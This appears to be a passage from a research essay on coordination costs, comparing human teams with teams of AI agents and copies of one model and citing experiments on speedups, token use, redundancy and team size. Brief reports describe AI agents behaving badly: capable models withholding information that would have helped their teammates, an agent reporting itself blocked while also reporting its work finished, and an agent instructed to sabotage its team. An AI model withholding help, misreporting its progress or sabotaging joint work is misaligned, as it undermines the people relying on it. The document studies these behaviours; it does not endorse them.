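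There are exceptions. A study of more than 600 projects at Finnish companies found no clear change in productivity as programs became larger, though it measured program size, not team size. Larger maintenance projects sometimes do better, because a team can handle similar requests together. Gut and Goldman also describe an analysis of industry data by Lavazza and colleagues, who discarded more than half of the records because of poor quality and in most cases found neither a gain nor a loss from scale.

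The GitHub studies test whether each person produces less in a larger team, which is a broader claim than Brooks's law, though they are often presented as tests of that law. Brooks's law concerns late projects, and most open-source projects have no schedule. A β of 0.7 is compatible with the law, because newcomers can delay a project for three months and still increase its output over the following two years. A direct test of the law would compare late projects that hired more people with equally late ones that did not.

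### Research projects across several universities

Research has no equivalent of the commit history, so studies of research output usually rely on what scientists report. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate their work and had fewer outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. The lower level of coordination statistically accounted for the difference in outcomes.

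Dividing responsibility for tasks among the investigators and passing knowledge between them stood out as predictors of good outcomes. Together these practices address both parts of the coordination problem, since people who have divided the work still need to learn what the others have found. It is less certain that adopting them would rescue a struggling project, because investigators who get along and have a clear research plan may find it easier both to divide tasks and to produce results.

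An earlier study by the same researchers, covering 62 collaborations from 1998 and 1999, helps to identify which differences hinder collaboration. NESCent, an American research centre, reprints the abstract in its reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as projects with fewer disciplines. Projects with leaders from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing the researchers together in person slightly reduced this disadvantage.

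A biologist and a statistician on the same corridor therefore seem to work together more easily than two biologists in different cities. Cummings listed some likely reasons in a talk, *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010). Distant colleagues talk less informally, know less about what the others are doing, misunderstand one another more and wait longer for work. Institutions also differ in which journals they value, how they treat authorship and what they require for promotion, so partners on the same project can want different things from it.

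These studies count the universities involved in a project rather than the people, so they can't provide an estimate of β for research. They do suggest that an estimate based on headcount would miss a large part of the coordination burden, since two twelve-scientist projects can span very different numbers of institutions.

### Rope pulling and lost effort

Nobody assigned the people in these studies to their groups. Popular software projects attract contributors, and ambitious research projects need more universities to take part, so the kind of project can affect both group size and output. In an experiment, researchers set the size of each group and give every group the same task.

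In the classic early study, published in 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope and found that the force per person fell as the group grew. Scholtes and colleagues note that he attributed this mainly to poor coordination, though he also considered motivation. People may fail to pull at exactly the same moment, or they may pull less hard because others are there to help, and measuring only the total force can't separate these two effects.

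In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues separated coordination losses from reduced effort in rope pulling. They placed a participant at the front of the rope, with several assistants behind who only pretended to pull. The participant believed the others were pulling but had nobody to coordinate with, so any drop in force had to come from reduced effort. Participants still pulled less hard than they did alone.

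Ingham's study made it possible to separate the output a group loses to reduced effort from the output it loses to poor coordination. As an invented example, suppose that a person pulls with a force of 100 alone and 85 when seven others only seem to be helping, and that a real group of eight averages 50 per person. Of the 50 lost per person, 15 comes from reduced effort and 35 from poor coordination.

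In 1979, Bibb Latané and colleagues measured how much noise people made when clapping and shouting in groups. Some participants were in real groups, while others wore blindfolds and headphones and only believed that they were in one. People made less noise when they thought others were joining in, and less still in real groups, where poor coordination also reduced the output. Latané's team called the reduced effort social loafing. Later research has mostly linked it to a lack of individual accountability, so a manager can reduce it by measuring each person's contribution, without shrinking the group.

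Repository data can't separate effort from coordination in this way. If members of a large open-source project write less code, they may be busy reading other people's changes, or they may have decided that someone else will do the work. Scholtes and colleagues examined only coordination and acknowledged that their data could not measure motivation.

### Experiments with harder tasks

Pulling a rope needs no information or division of labour, so a group can gain little from its members' different skills. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) instead studied crisis mapping, in which people sort through messages about a disaster and map what happened where. The 47 teams worked online and had between 1 and 32 people each.

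Team members put in less effort than people who worked independently, partly because they chose easier, less productive parts of the task. This kind of loafing would not have shown up in a count of hours, because people can spend hours on work that contributes little. But members also collaborated more as teams grew, and in the largest teams the gains from collaboration outweighed the loss of effort, so these teams did better than an equal number of people working separately.

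Comparing each team with an equal number of independent workers is valuable because thirty-two people will nearly always map more events than one person, whether or not teamwork helps. Open-source data don't allow this comparison, since nobody observes the same contributors building the same program separately. However, the experiment had only 47 teams spread over a wide range of sizes, so it had few of any one size and can't show precisely how output changes with team size.

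In a 2021 experiment, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues varied the complexity of one kind of task. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible without breaking rules about who could live near whom. The more complex versions had more students, rooms and rules. The researchers first tested people individually, then randomly assigned them to work alone or in a group. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex problems but not on simple ones, where the time they spent interacting was mostly wasted.

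This helps explain why studies of team size can disagree without any being wrong. The same group may waste time on an easy problem but do better than separate individuals on a hard one. A β estimated from routine bug fixes would then be a poor guide to a project that nobody knows how to divide.

Even the complex problems in such experiments are simple compared with research. *Better together?* used a similar room-assignment task. In the harder version, participants placed nine students in six rooms under eight constraints, and they rated the mental load at only about 5 out of 9. They knew the goal and the rules from the start, and researchers could score an answer immediately.

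A research team often has to decide what the question is, and may wait months to learn whether its answer was right. Short experiments also leave out the weeks newcomers need to learn a project and the queues for shared equipment, so they can underestimate how much time a team loses by adding people. But they can also overestimate this loss, because they give strangers little time to learn who is good at what. A laboratory whose members have worked together for five years may coordinate much better than a group that met an hour ago.

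## Argument from analogy: which human coordination costs copies would share

Copies of one model can share a working context, so they could start with much of the advantage that an established laboratory has over a new one. Whether they would also avoid the losses seen in human groups depends on what causes each loss.

| Cost in human groups | Likely size for copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Much smaller | A copy can start with a colleague's working context |
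| Career incentives, disputes over credit | Much smaller | Copies have no careers, though a badly chosen target can still distort their work |
| Fatigue, lost motivation | Much smaller | An operator can replace a copy with a fresh one |
| Slow speech | Smaller | Copies read and write fast, but they still have to read |
| Waiting for experiments | Similar | The next experiment depends on the last result |
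| Limited memory for others' work | Similar | A working context has a maximum size |
| Combining and checking results | Similar or larger | Output can grow faster than the ability to check it |
| Out-of-date information | Similar or larger | Fast workers do more between updates |
| Shared blind spots | Probably larger | Copies have the same training |

These are judgments about causes, not measurements.

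### Costs that should shrink

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including management. He asks what would happen if Google had a million AI software engineers, all copies of its best engineers with "all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". He thinks most forecasters pay too much attention to how clever one model will be and too little to what many copies could do together. He is only 25 percent sure that his picture is roughly right.

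The saving on training is already visible on a small scale. *Self-Defining Systems* (Anderson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly hit the same faults when installing software on new cloud machines. The agent wrote a guide to fixing them, and the time per installation fell from about 90 minutes with human help to about 6 minutes without it. Human teams write such guides too, but each newcomer needs time to absorb them.

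Patel also expects no "principal-agent problem" inside such a company, meaning that workers would not pursue their own interests at their employer's expense. Trammell adds that AI models presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, similarly argued that copies of a brain emulation, a hypothetical program that imitates a particular person's brain, could cooperate even where no law made them do so, if their motives were identical and stable. Because the copies' values might drift apart with experience, Shulman suggested deleting each copy after a short time and restarting from the same saved state.

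The economist Robin Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two copies that both want a project to succeed can still run the same experiment or disagree about which result to trust. Hanson expected copies of one highly trained mind to coordinate only "a bit better" than other workers, and thought contracts, property rights and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described.

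AI agents can have bad incentives even though they have no careers to advance. Anderson and colleagues repeat the computer scientist David Patterson's warning that people optimize for whatever benchmark is chosen, and extend it to agents. An agent told to make a program faster may make it less reliable.

Shulman proposed avoiding fatigue by saving an emulation at its most productive moment and starting a fresh copy from that state for every short task. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Language models don't get tired, but a long working context can confuse them, especially when it contains similar pieces of code, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). A fresh copy solves that problem too, but it lacks whatever the old one learned after the save.

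An operator can save a new state after each useful lesson, but a thousand copies working on different tasks will soon have a thousand different states. Hanson doubted that anyone could easily merge them into one mind, and thought that relying on brief copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation. Patel expects a central model to absorb what its copies learn through written summaries, direct exchange of the numbers a model computes with, or edits to its weights. Present agents are far from this. They add to their working context during a task but don't change their weights, as Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. The other copies therefore mostly have to read about one copy's lesson as text.

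Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" if copies could exchange internal numbers instead of sentences. He also sees a reason to keep some form of language, because putting a thought into few words forces the speaker to work out what matters. *The Mythical Agent-Month* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the programmer Jason Gorman: "Coordinating humans or agents, it's still coordination." Gorman is right that a thousand agents who all need to coordinate with one another have as many channels as a thousand people. But each channel could take much less time, and in the half-hour example, cutting that time tenfold made the best group size ten times as large.

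Copies might also learn to organize themselves. In 2025, Anthropic's research tool relied on long written instructions that fixed each agent's role and how many agents to start. Epoch AI's researchers, writing that year, expected developers to train models to make these choices themselves, including how to settle conflicts between agents that edit the same files. They conceded that large gains require tasks that split into parts with little shared context. They believed most economically valuable work splits this way, but called the actual share an open problem.

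### Costs that should remain

Copying a researcher does not shorten a training run. Researchers have to choose which experiments to try, and they often need the last result to choose well. A chain of such experiments gets shorter only with faster chips or better methods. Trammell considers the objection that a company with enough chips could instead run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result, but a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values.

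Copies also can't all know everything the others are doing. Suppose 1,000 copies each finish one small experiment an hour and describe it in 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Each copy would have to read about a million tokens an hour to keep up, and the group would read about a billion. Summaries would reduce the reading, but whoever writes them has to guess which details each copy will need.

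Speed makes outdated information a bigger problem. If copies work 30 times as fast as people and exchange results once a day, each does about a month's work between updates. Some will spend that month on an idea another copy has already disproved.

Combining the work can be harder than producing it. Liang calculates that a process of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, succeeds only 37 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a program assembled from 100 copies' contributions if one flaw would break it. The 37 percent figure assumes that failures are independent. Copies that tend to fail on the same occasions would produce a flawless program more often, but they would be worse at finding one another's mistakes.

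### Shared blind spots

Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20 percent of the time. Two reviewers who judge independently will both miss it 4 percent of the time. If copies miss exactly the same cases, they will all miss it 20 percent of the time, whether there are two copies or a hundred.

Real copies fall somewhere in between. Human groups get much of their variety without anyone planning it, since their members went to different schools and learned from different failures. An operator has to create variety among copies by giving them different instructions and evidence or by training them further in different directions. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

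Giving a hundred copies different further training would reduce redundancy but lose some of the savings on coordination. The copies would no longer have the same skills or quite the same aims, so their operator would have to test each version separately and learn which tasks to trust it with. But Hanson argued that if a collective keeps all its copies identical, the mind that is best on average may be much worse than a specialist at each particular task.

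### Does the work itself divide?

Anderson and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Washington, use the term "scalable agency" for the optimistic view. They write that human engineering capacity grows more slowly than headcount, whereas agentic workforces "can in theory expand nearly instantaneously with available compute". The first claim is about how much output each extra worker adds, but the second is about how quickly a company can add workers. A company could therefore start a thousand agents in a minute and still get little extra output from the last nine hundred.

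Their case study can't show how output grows with the number of agents, because they didn't compare different numbers. They had coding agents build two programs that run language models. The first took 35 days to build and produced about 1,700 tokens a second, close to the 1,760 of an existing program used as a benchmark. The second took two days and reached 1,200, but it was meant to have simpler code, and the agents benefited from what they had learned about installation. In both projects, people set the goals, divided the system into parts and designed the tests.

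The agents also got stuck after trying several known ways to beat the benchmark program, and proposed no fundamentally different design. More copies with the same instructions might well have tried the same things. Anderson and colleagues' approach includes exploring thousands of design ideas in parallel. Their *Research Agenda* lists sharing context and quickly rejecting bad ideas among the research problems they still have to solve.

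Sceptics think that even without friction between workers, it would still be hard to find enough different, useful things for them to do. Nathan Lambert argues in his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* that putting more agents on a problem brings more "loss and repetition". Trammell writes that a million AI researchers would need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread themselves over promising directions and fit their work together. He expects easier coordination to bring a large one-time gain but not an unlimited one.

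Liang goes further and assumes, without deriving it, that each new insight depends on the one before. On this view, a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year of insights in about four days, while a hundred extra copies at human speed would not help. Even if the assumption holds, extra copies could speed up progress by trying several plausible next steps at once, unless nobody can say what those steps are or all the copies prefer the same one.

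### Coordination among the people who direct agents

For now, people direct most agents, and they have to coordinate with one another. Liang models a project on which n people work, each with agents. The time it takes is

cE/n + (β + γτ)n.

The best team size is the square root of cE/(β + γτ). E is the size of the task, and c is the human work that remains per unit of the task once agents help. β is the ordinary cost of coordinating with each extra colleague. τ is the factor by which agents multiply each person's output, and γ is the cost of fitting that extra output together.

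In Liang's example, the best team has 100 people without agents and 18 when agents make each person ten times as productive. Most of this reduction happens in the model because there is less human work to share out, although Liang concludes that agents make coordination worse. The best team would still shrink from 100 people to 32 if the extra integration cost γ were zero. Adding that cost shrinks the team further to 18 and raises the shortest possible completion time from 32 units to 55, which is still less than the 100 units the project would need without agents.

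Liang chose the value of γ rather than measuring it, so the claim that agents worsen coordination is an assumption of the model. If agents took over combining results, γ could be close to zero. Liang cites data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, who wrote more code with AI tools while their companies delivered software no faster. Coordination might explain this, but so might slow testing or unneeded code. The developers were also using tools from early and mid-2025.

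*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory that starts more projects when research becomes cheaper. AI can therefore make scientific teams larger at first and smaller later, when machines do most of the tasks. For research that software could eventually do in full, Fourie's median estimate is that teams begin to shrink when AI does 91 percent of the tasks. Liang's model rules out the initial growth because it holds the project fixed.

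The data are not yet enough to choose between them. Fourie followed 2,279 lead investigators and, up to December 2025, detected no difference between those who did mostly computational work and those who did mostly physical experiments in how their team sizes changed. According to survey evidence, researchers' use of coding agents surged that same month, so any effect on published papers would come later. He also cites a study by Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse that links AI use to larger teams, but that link may arise because ambitious projects attract both more people and more AI use.

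Both models count people. Liang's model also assumes that people supply the intentions, so it does not cover a collective in which agents set the goals and judge the results.

### A collective can be many small teams

Even if small teams really are more disruptive, as the citation studies suggest, an enormous AI collective would not necessarily do conservative work, because thirty thousand agents could work as 6,000 teams of five. Patel suggests copying whole teams that have worked well and giving each copy a different project. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of brain emulations, likewise expects that employers would usually copy whole teams together.

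A manager could then use the finding about small teams to decide how to organize the agents, but not how many to run. If small teams are better at opening new directions, she can use them for that and form larger ones to develop what they find. If Huang and Xie are right that larger teams are more disruptive, she can make the teams larger. In human science, millions of researchers already work at the same time in teams of a few people each.

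Splitting a collective into small groups may still not produce the kind of work that small human teams do. If people form small teams because they already have a speculative idea, putting agents into groups of five would not give them such ideas.

The groups also have to choose different topics. Suppose 1,000 teams each pick one of 1,000 equally promising directions. If they choose independently and at random, they will cover about 632 of them. If nine in ten teams choose among the same 20 favourites, they will cover only about 115. Six thousand copies of one good team could behave like this, whereas human teams with different histories have more reason to choose differently. A coordinator could assign the directions, but if it were a copy of the same model, it would probably choose the same favourites.

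Separate teams also depend on each other when they share computing power. If a company has chips for 50 two-week training runs at a time, one run for each of 1,000 teams takes 40 weeks, whatever size the teams are. Somebody has to decide which teams go first. If a single committee or model ranks all the proposals, it may favour safe ones, as grant reviewers may. Giving every team an equal share of the chips avoids this, but then no team has enough for a large experiment.

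Separate teams lose most of their independence when their results have to go into one product, such as a company's flagship model. Suppose 200 teams each find a change that improves the model when tested alone, and each test of a combination takes two days. Adding the changes one at a time would take about 400 days. Merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one model is left, would take eight rounds, or 16 days, if the company can run the tests in parallel and every merge works. If the last merge fails, the cause may be an interaction among any of the 200 changes, and the teams will have to work together to find it, even if they had no need to communicate before.

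## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Experiments can measure the coordination costs of copies, whose size we can't learn by reasoning about causes. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups compared single agents with teams, mostly of two to thirty agents working on short tasks.

### Twenty functions, one to five programmers

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave small programming projects to teams of one to five agents. The projects were a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of made-up sales data and a program that draws vector graphics. Each project had twenty functions, each with its own file and tests. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

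The researchers varied how many functions depended on earlier ones. In the highly parallel version, agents could write 18 of the 20 functions in any order. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain in which each used the one before it, and in the highly serial version, 16 formed such a chain. By Amdahl's law, five agents can finish these versions at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one, respectively.

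In the first experiment, an ordinary computer program assigned every function to an agent before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents chose their own functions and messaged one another about their choices. The median speedup was 1.36 times with assigned work and 0.88 times when agents divided it themselves, so the typical self-organized team took longer than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests during the work was 4 in the first experiment and 19 in the second.

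Conflicts between agents' work explain many of those failures. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes. They replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round, and they tried to write functions before the ones they relied on existed. The setup locked files in use, but this evidently did not prevent the conflicts. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned on three.

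Self-organized teams also had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but finished no task. For thirteen rounds in a row, one agent reported that it was blocked, but also that the code for the remaining functions was written and passed its tests. The number of messages grew with team size.

Letting agents choose their own work reduced delays from stragglers, the agents that take much longer than the rest. The median gap between the slowest agent and the others was 1.42 seconds per round in self-organized teams and 2.64 seconds in assigned ones, but this saved far too little time to make up for the conflicts.

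The results probably make the self-organized teams look better than they were, because Mieczkowski and colleagues reran any run that hit the limit on rounds, and only self-organized teams hit it. GPT-5.2 teams needed 60 reruns, Claude teams 26 and Gemini teams 5.

The assigned teams had their own advantage, though, because the researchers had already split the project into functions, listed which depended on which and written the tests. That would be a large part of the work on a research project. The experiment therefore shows how much a good division of labour helps once somebody has it, but not how often a manager, human or AI, would find one.

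### What the extra speed costs

On the highly serial projects, assigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast. That speedup was close to the limit under Amdahl's law, which averages about 1.16 for teams of two to five. Agents with nothing to do kept generating text. In one run on a mixed project, 45 percent of replies achieved nothing, and many of them congratulated a teammate on finishing another function.

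On highly parallel projects, the typical assigned team was about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, and token use rose more nearly in proportion to speed than on less parallel projects. In self-organized teams, token use rose with team size on every kind of project, but speed did not.

A 13 percent gain in speed may be worth the extra tokens to a company with spare chips and a deadline. If chips are scarce, the company could instead use those tokens for nearly five more single-agent projects.

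### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

In most of these comparisons, larger teams also use more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove that difference by giving a single agent about the same total reasoning budget as a whole team. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using nine models, the strongest of which are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

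The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned subtasks and reviewed the results. In the third, all the agents discussed the task together. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

The table shows how three of these structures changed the success rate compared with a single agent. For example, a coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent.

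| Task | Success of one agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | -35% | +0.2% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | -11% | -1% | +6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | -15% | -3% | -5% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | -70% | -50% | -42% |

On a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks, agents working separately did 2 percent better than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19 percent worse. Across all tasks and team structures, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average.

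Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why finance and crafting differ so much. An analyst's question about a merger can be split among agents: one reads the news, another reads the company's regulatory filings, a third studies the effects on its operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used their budget on messages to each other about these subtasks.

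Difficulty alone doesn't distinguish the finance benchmark from the crafting one. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and these two scored 0.41 and 0.42.

A coordinator thus did badly on a serial task, while Mieczkowski's assigned teams did no worse than a single agent on theirs. The results differed because of who divided the work. Mieczkowski's program had all the dependencies and gave each chain of dependent steps to one agent, whereas Kim's coordinator had to work out the division itself and sometimes split up work that one agent should have done.

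The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Kim and colleagues tested the software and command-line benchmarks on only 20 problems per combination, so each success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models reduces this error, but a 3 percent change on software issues could easily be chance.

### How communication grew

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning and response per task. Agents working separately took 58 percent more turns in total, teams that discussed the task 263 percent more, teams with a coordinator 285 percent more, and the combined structure 515 percent more. The combined structure had about the same success rate as teams with only a coordinator, but used 44 turns per task instead of 28.

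Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72. Doubling a team would then multiply its turns by 3.3, whereas the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples when a large team doubles. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. But they fitted it to averages for very small teams with different structures, so it mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of letting them talk more.

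When a team of agents has a fixed compute budget, communication leaves less of it for reasoning, and Kim and colleagues concluded that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. This applies to a laboratory that must split the chips it already owns. If a laboratory bought chips for each new copy, every copy would have a full budget, and its teams might do better than the ones Kim and colleagues tested.

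The researchers also ran two Gemini models in teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, discussion teams peaked at a smaller size, and adding agents under a coordinator improved results little beyond five.

The study's best-known claim is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Part of this is arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 63 percent of the time can't improve by 81 percent without exceeding 100 percent. The statistical support is also weaker than 260 results would suggest, because they all come from six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for that, the term in their analysis that directly represents the claim showed a tendency instead of a confirmed effect. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16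 further cases, but those came from two benchmarks.

They also estimated that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the text that the agents generated, and they measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### Thirty agents and one question

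The agents in those experiments were supposed to do different things. Bertalanič and Fortuna instead gave the same question to every agent in teams of up to thirty and measured how much the answers repeated one another. Most of their models were small ones that anyone can download, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge and a set of word problems with numerical answers.

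Each agent first answered alone, then twice saw the other agents' answers and revised its own. The main measure is an effective team size, calculated from the spread of final answers. Thirty agents that all agree count as one, and thirty that split evenly between two answers count as two. After both revisions, thirty copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B counted as about 1.2 agents on both multiple-choice tests and about 1.8 on the word problems.

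Some of this ceiling is built into the measure, because a question with four options can't produce an effective size above four, even if all thirty agents guess at random. Still, 1.2 is far below four, and on the multiple-choice tests Bertalanič and Fortuna got matching results from a second measure, based on whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions.

On one of the multiple-choice tests, the copies agreed almost completely before seeing each other's answers, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. On the word problems, their agreement started at 0.51, and debate raised it to 0.78.

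Two further versions of the experiment tested what the debate contributed. In one, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. In the other, it saw answers to unrelated questions, which could help only by prompting it to think again. Thirty agents then kept an effective size of about six on the word problems, three times as large as after debate.

The teams that debated were still about as accurate as the others. Accuracy on the word problems rose from about 10 percent to between 26 and 28 percent. The gain was 16.4 percentage points with debate and 18.2 when agents saw only their own answers, so nearly all of the benefit apparently came from agents revisiting their answers. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective team member.

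The loss of independence did little harm here because the team only had to settle on one answer. It would matter more in choosing research topics.

Mixing models raised the ceiling but did not remove it. With equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the ceiling rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one multiple-choice test, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna call mixing the only change they tested that escapes the ceiling, but by their own figures thirty agents from three model families still counted as fewer than three.

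### Diverse teams and diluted experts

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring accuracy. They compared identical agents with agents that had different models or instructions, again mostly using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On seven benchmarks, adding identical agents helped at first and then hardly at all, and two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

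They explain this by counting "effective channels", which are sources of evidence that don't repeat one another. If each new channel uncovers a fraction α of the evidence the team still lacks, a fraction (1 - α)^K remains undiscovered after K channels. When α is 0.3, two channels yield 51 percent of the evidence, five yield 83 percent and ten yield 97 percent. Sixteen copies that think so alike that they amount to two channels would find 51 percent, the same as two agents that think differently.

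The benefit depends on how the agents differ. In one comparison, the teams used the same three models and differed only in the personas in their instructions. On school-level arithmetic problems, sixteen agents voting together scored 92.1 percent with varied personas and 89.7 percent with a shared one. Two agents with different personas scored 87.3 percent, so in this case they did not match the sixteen. Varying only the personas is easy, but it seems to help less than the headline result suggests.

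A team of different models can also do worse than its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four agents in a group without roles or a leader, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. In one task from research on human groups, the team had to rank fifteen items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and in some runs one agent had all the expert information. The team did worse than that agent would have done alone, even when the researchers told everyone who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert when they are told who it is.

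Teams also scored below their best member on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the teams included models as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their scores were 6.3 to 41.1 percent lower. If the best member gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the team would get about 75 right at the smallest loss and about 47 at the largest.

Pappu and colleagues traced the problem to compromise. The agents recognized expertise fairly well, but then settled on a position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams compromised more and performed worse. But because the agents compromised, one told to sabotage the team did little damage.

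These findings seem to conflict because the studies compared teams with different baselines. Suppose three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right 78 percent of the time, so the team beats every member. If the three are copies that make identical mistakes, voting leaves them at 70 percent. If their mistakes are independent but one agent is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent, the vote is right 79 percent of the time, which is better than the average member but much worse than the best one.

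Diversity therefore helps most among agents of similar ability. Kim and colleagues' results fit this. When they mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator to search the web, the mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams that discussed the task did 2 points better, and the stronger model accounted for most of that gain. A laboratory whose best model is far ahead of the rest will have trouble finding other models that add useful diversity.

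### A best team size of eight?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. All agents ran on the same Kimi model. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams.

Wu, Liang and Hu call this the optimal population, but tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency. If one agent builds a program with 100,000 tokens and eight agents build the same program with 60,000 each, tokens per agent fall by 40 percent, but the program takes 4.8 times as many tokens. Adding an agent that did nothing would also lower the average. In this experiment, total token use rose with every increase in team size, and the researchers did not measure whether larger teams worked faster or produced better programs.

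Kim's Gemini 2.0 Flash teams did best with seven agents, and Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend about ten on hard questions. These numbers refer to different things (success under a fixed budget, independent answers to one question, and tokens per agent), and there is no reason why those should peak at the same number of agents, so the results don't establish a natural team size.

In a second, more informative test, Wu, Liang and Hu organized agents like Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists that mostly communicate through it, and had them build five applications. These teams completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an existing system that gives agents roles like those in a software company. The surgical teams also used four times as many tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

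The surgical team completed 85.7 percent of the functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, a coding tool that served as the single-agent comparison. The team used about the same number of tokens and took a third longer, mostly because of one slow project. With only five applications, it is hard to tell whether the team actually performed better.

### Do stronger models waste less?

If teamwork is just another skill that weak models lack, the losses should shrink as models improve. One result from Mieczkowski's experiment with assigned work fits this prediction. On highly parallel projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall measurably short of the speed that Amdahl's law allows, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did. But when the agents had to divide the work themselves, all three models were slower.

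Kim and colleagues found that stronger models succeeded more often in every team structure. They saw no sign that the gain accelerated among the most capable models, as it might if those models had learned to coordinate. A stronger model also does more on its own, which raises the standard a team has to beat.

Redundancy grew with ability in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. The ceiling for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was about 1.0 on the multiple-choice tests and 1.3 on the word problems, lower than for the smaller version. A small model trained to reason at length answered 87 percent of the questions on one test correctly by itself, and five copies of it counted as 1.02. Good models often agree because they are right, and the measure doesn't distinguish shared correct answers from shared mistakes, so this redundancy is less of a concern than it may seem.

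Agents that are able to help one another are also not always willing to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which agents were told to maximize the group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information that would have helped others, though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing largely stopped this, and explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the results of models that had been trying to cooperate but doing it badly.

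Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. On balance, the experiments give little reason to expect that more capable models will automatically work better together. They offer more support for the idea that instructions and incentives matter, and both are easy to change. The newest models tested came out in early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Developers could also train models specifically to divide work, as Epoch AI's researchers expected, and results from models that were only given instructions would then soon be out of date.

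### From thirty agents to thousands

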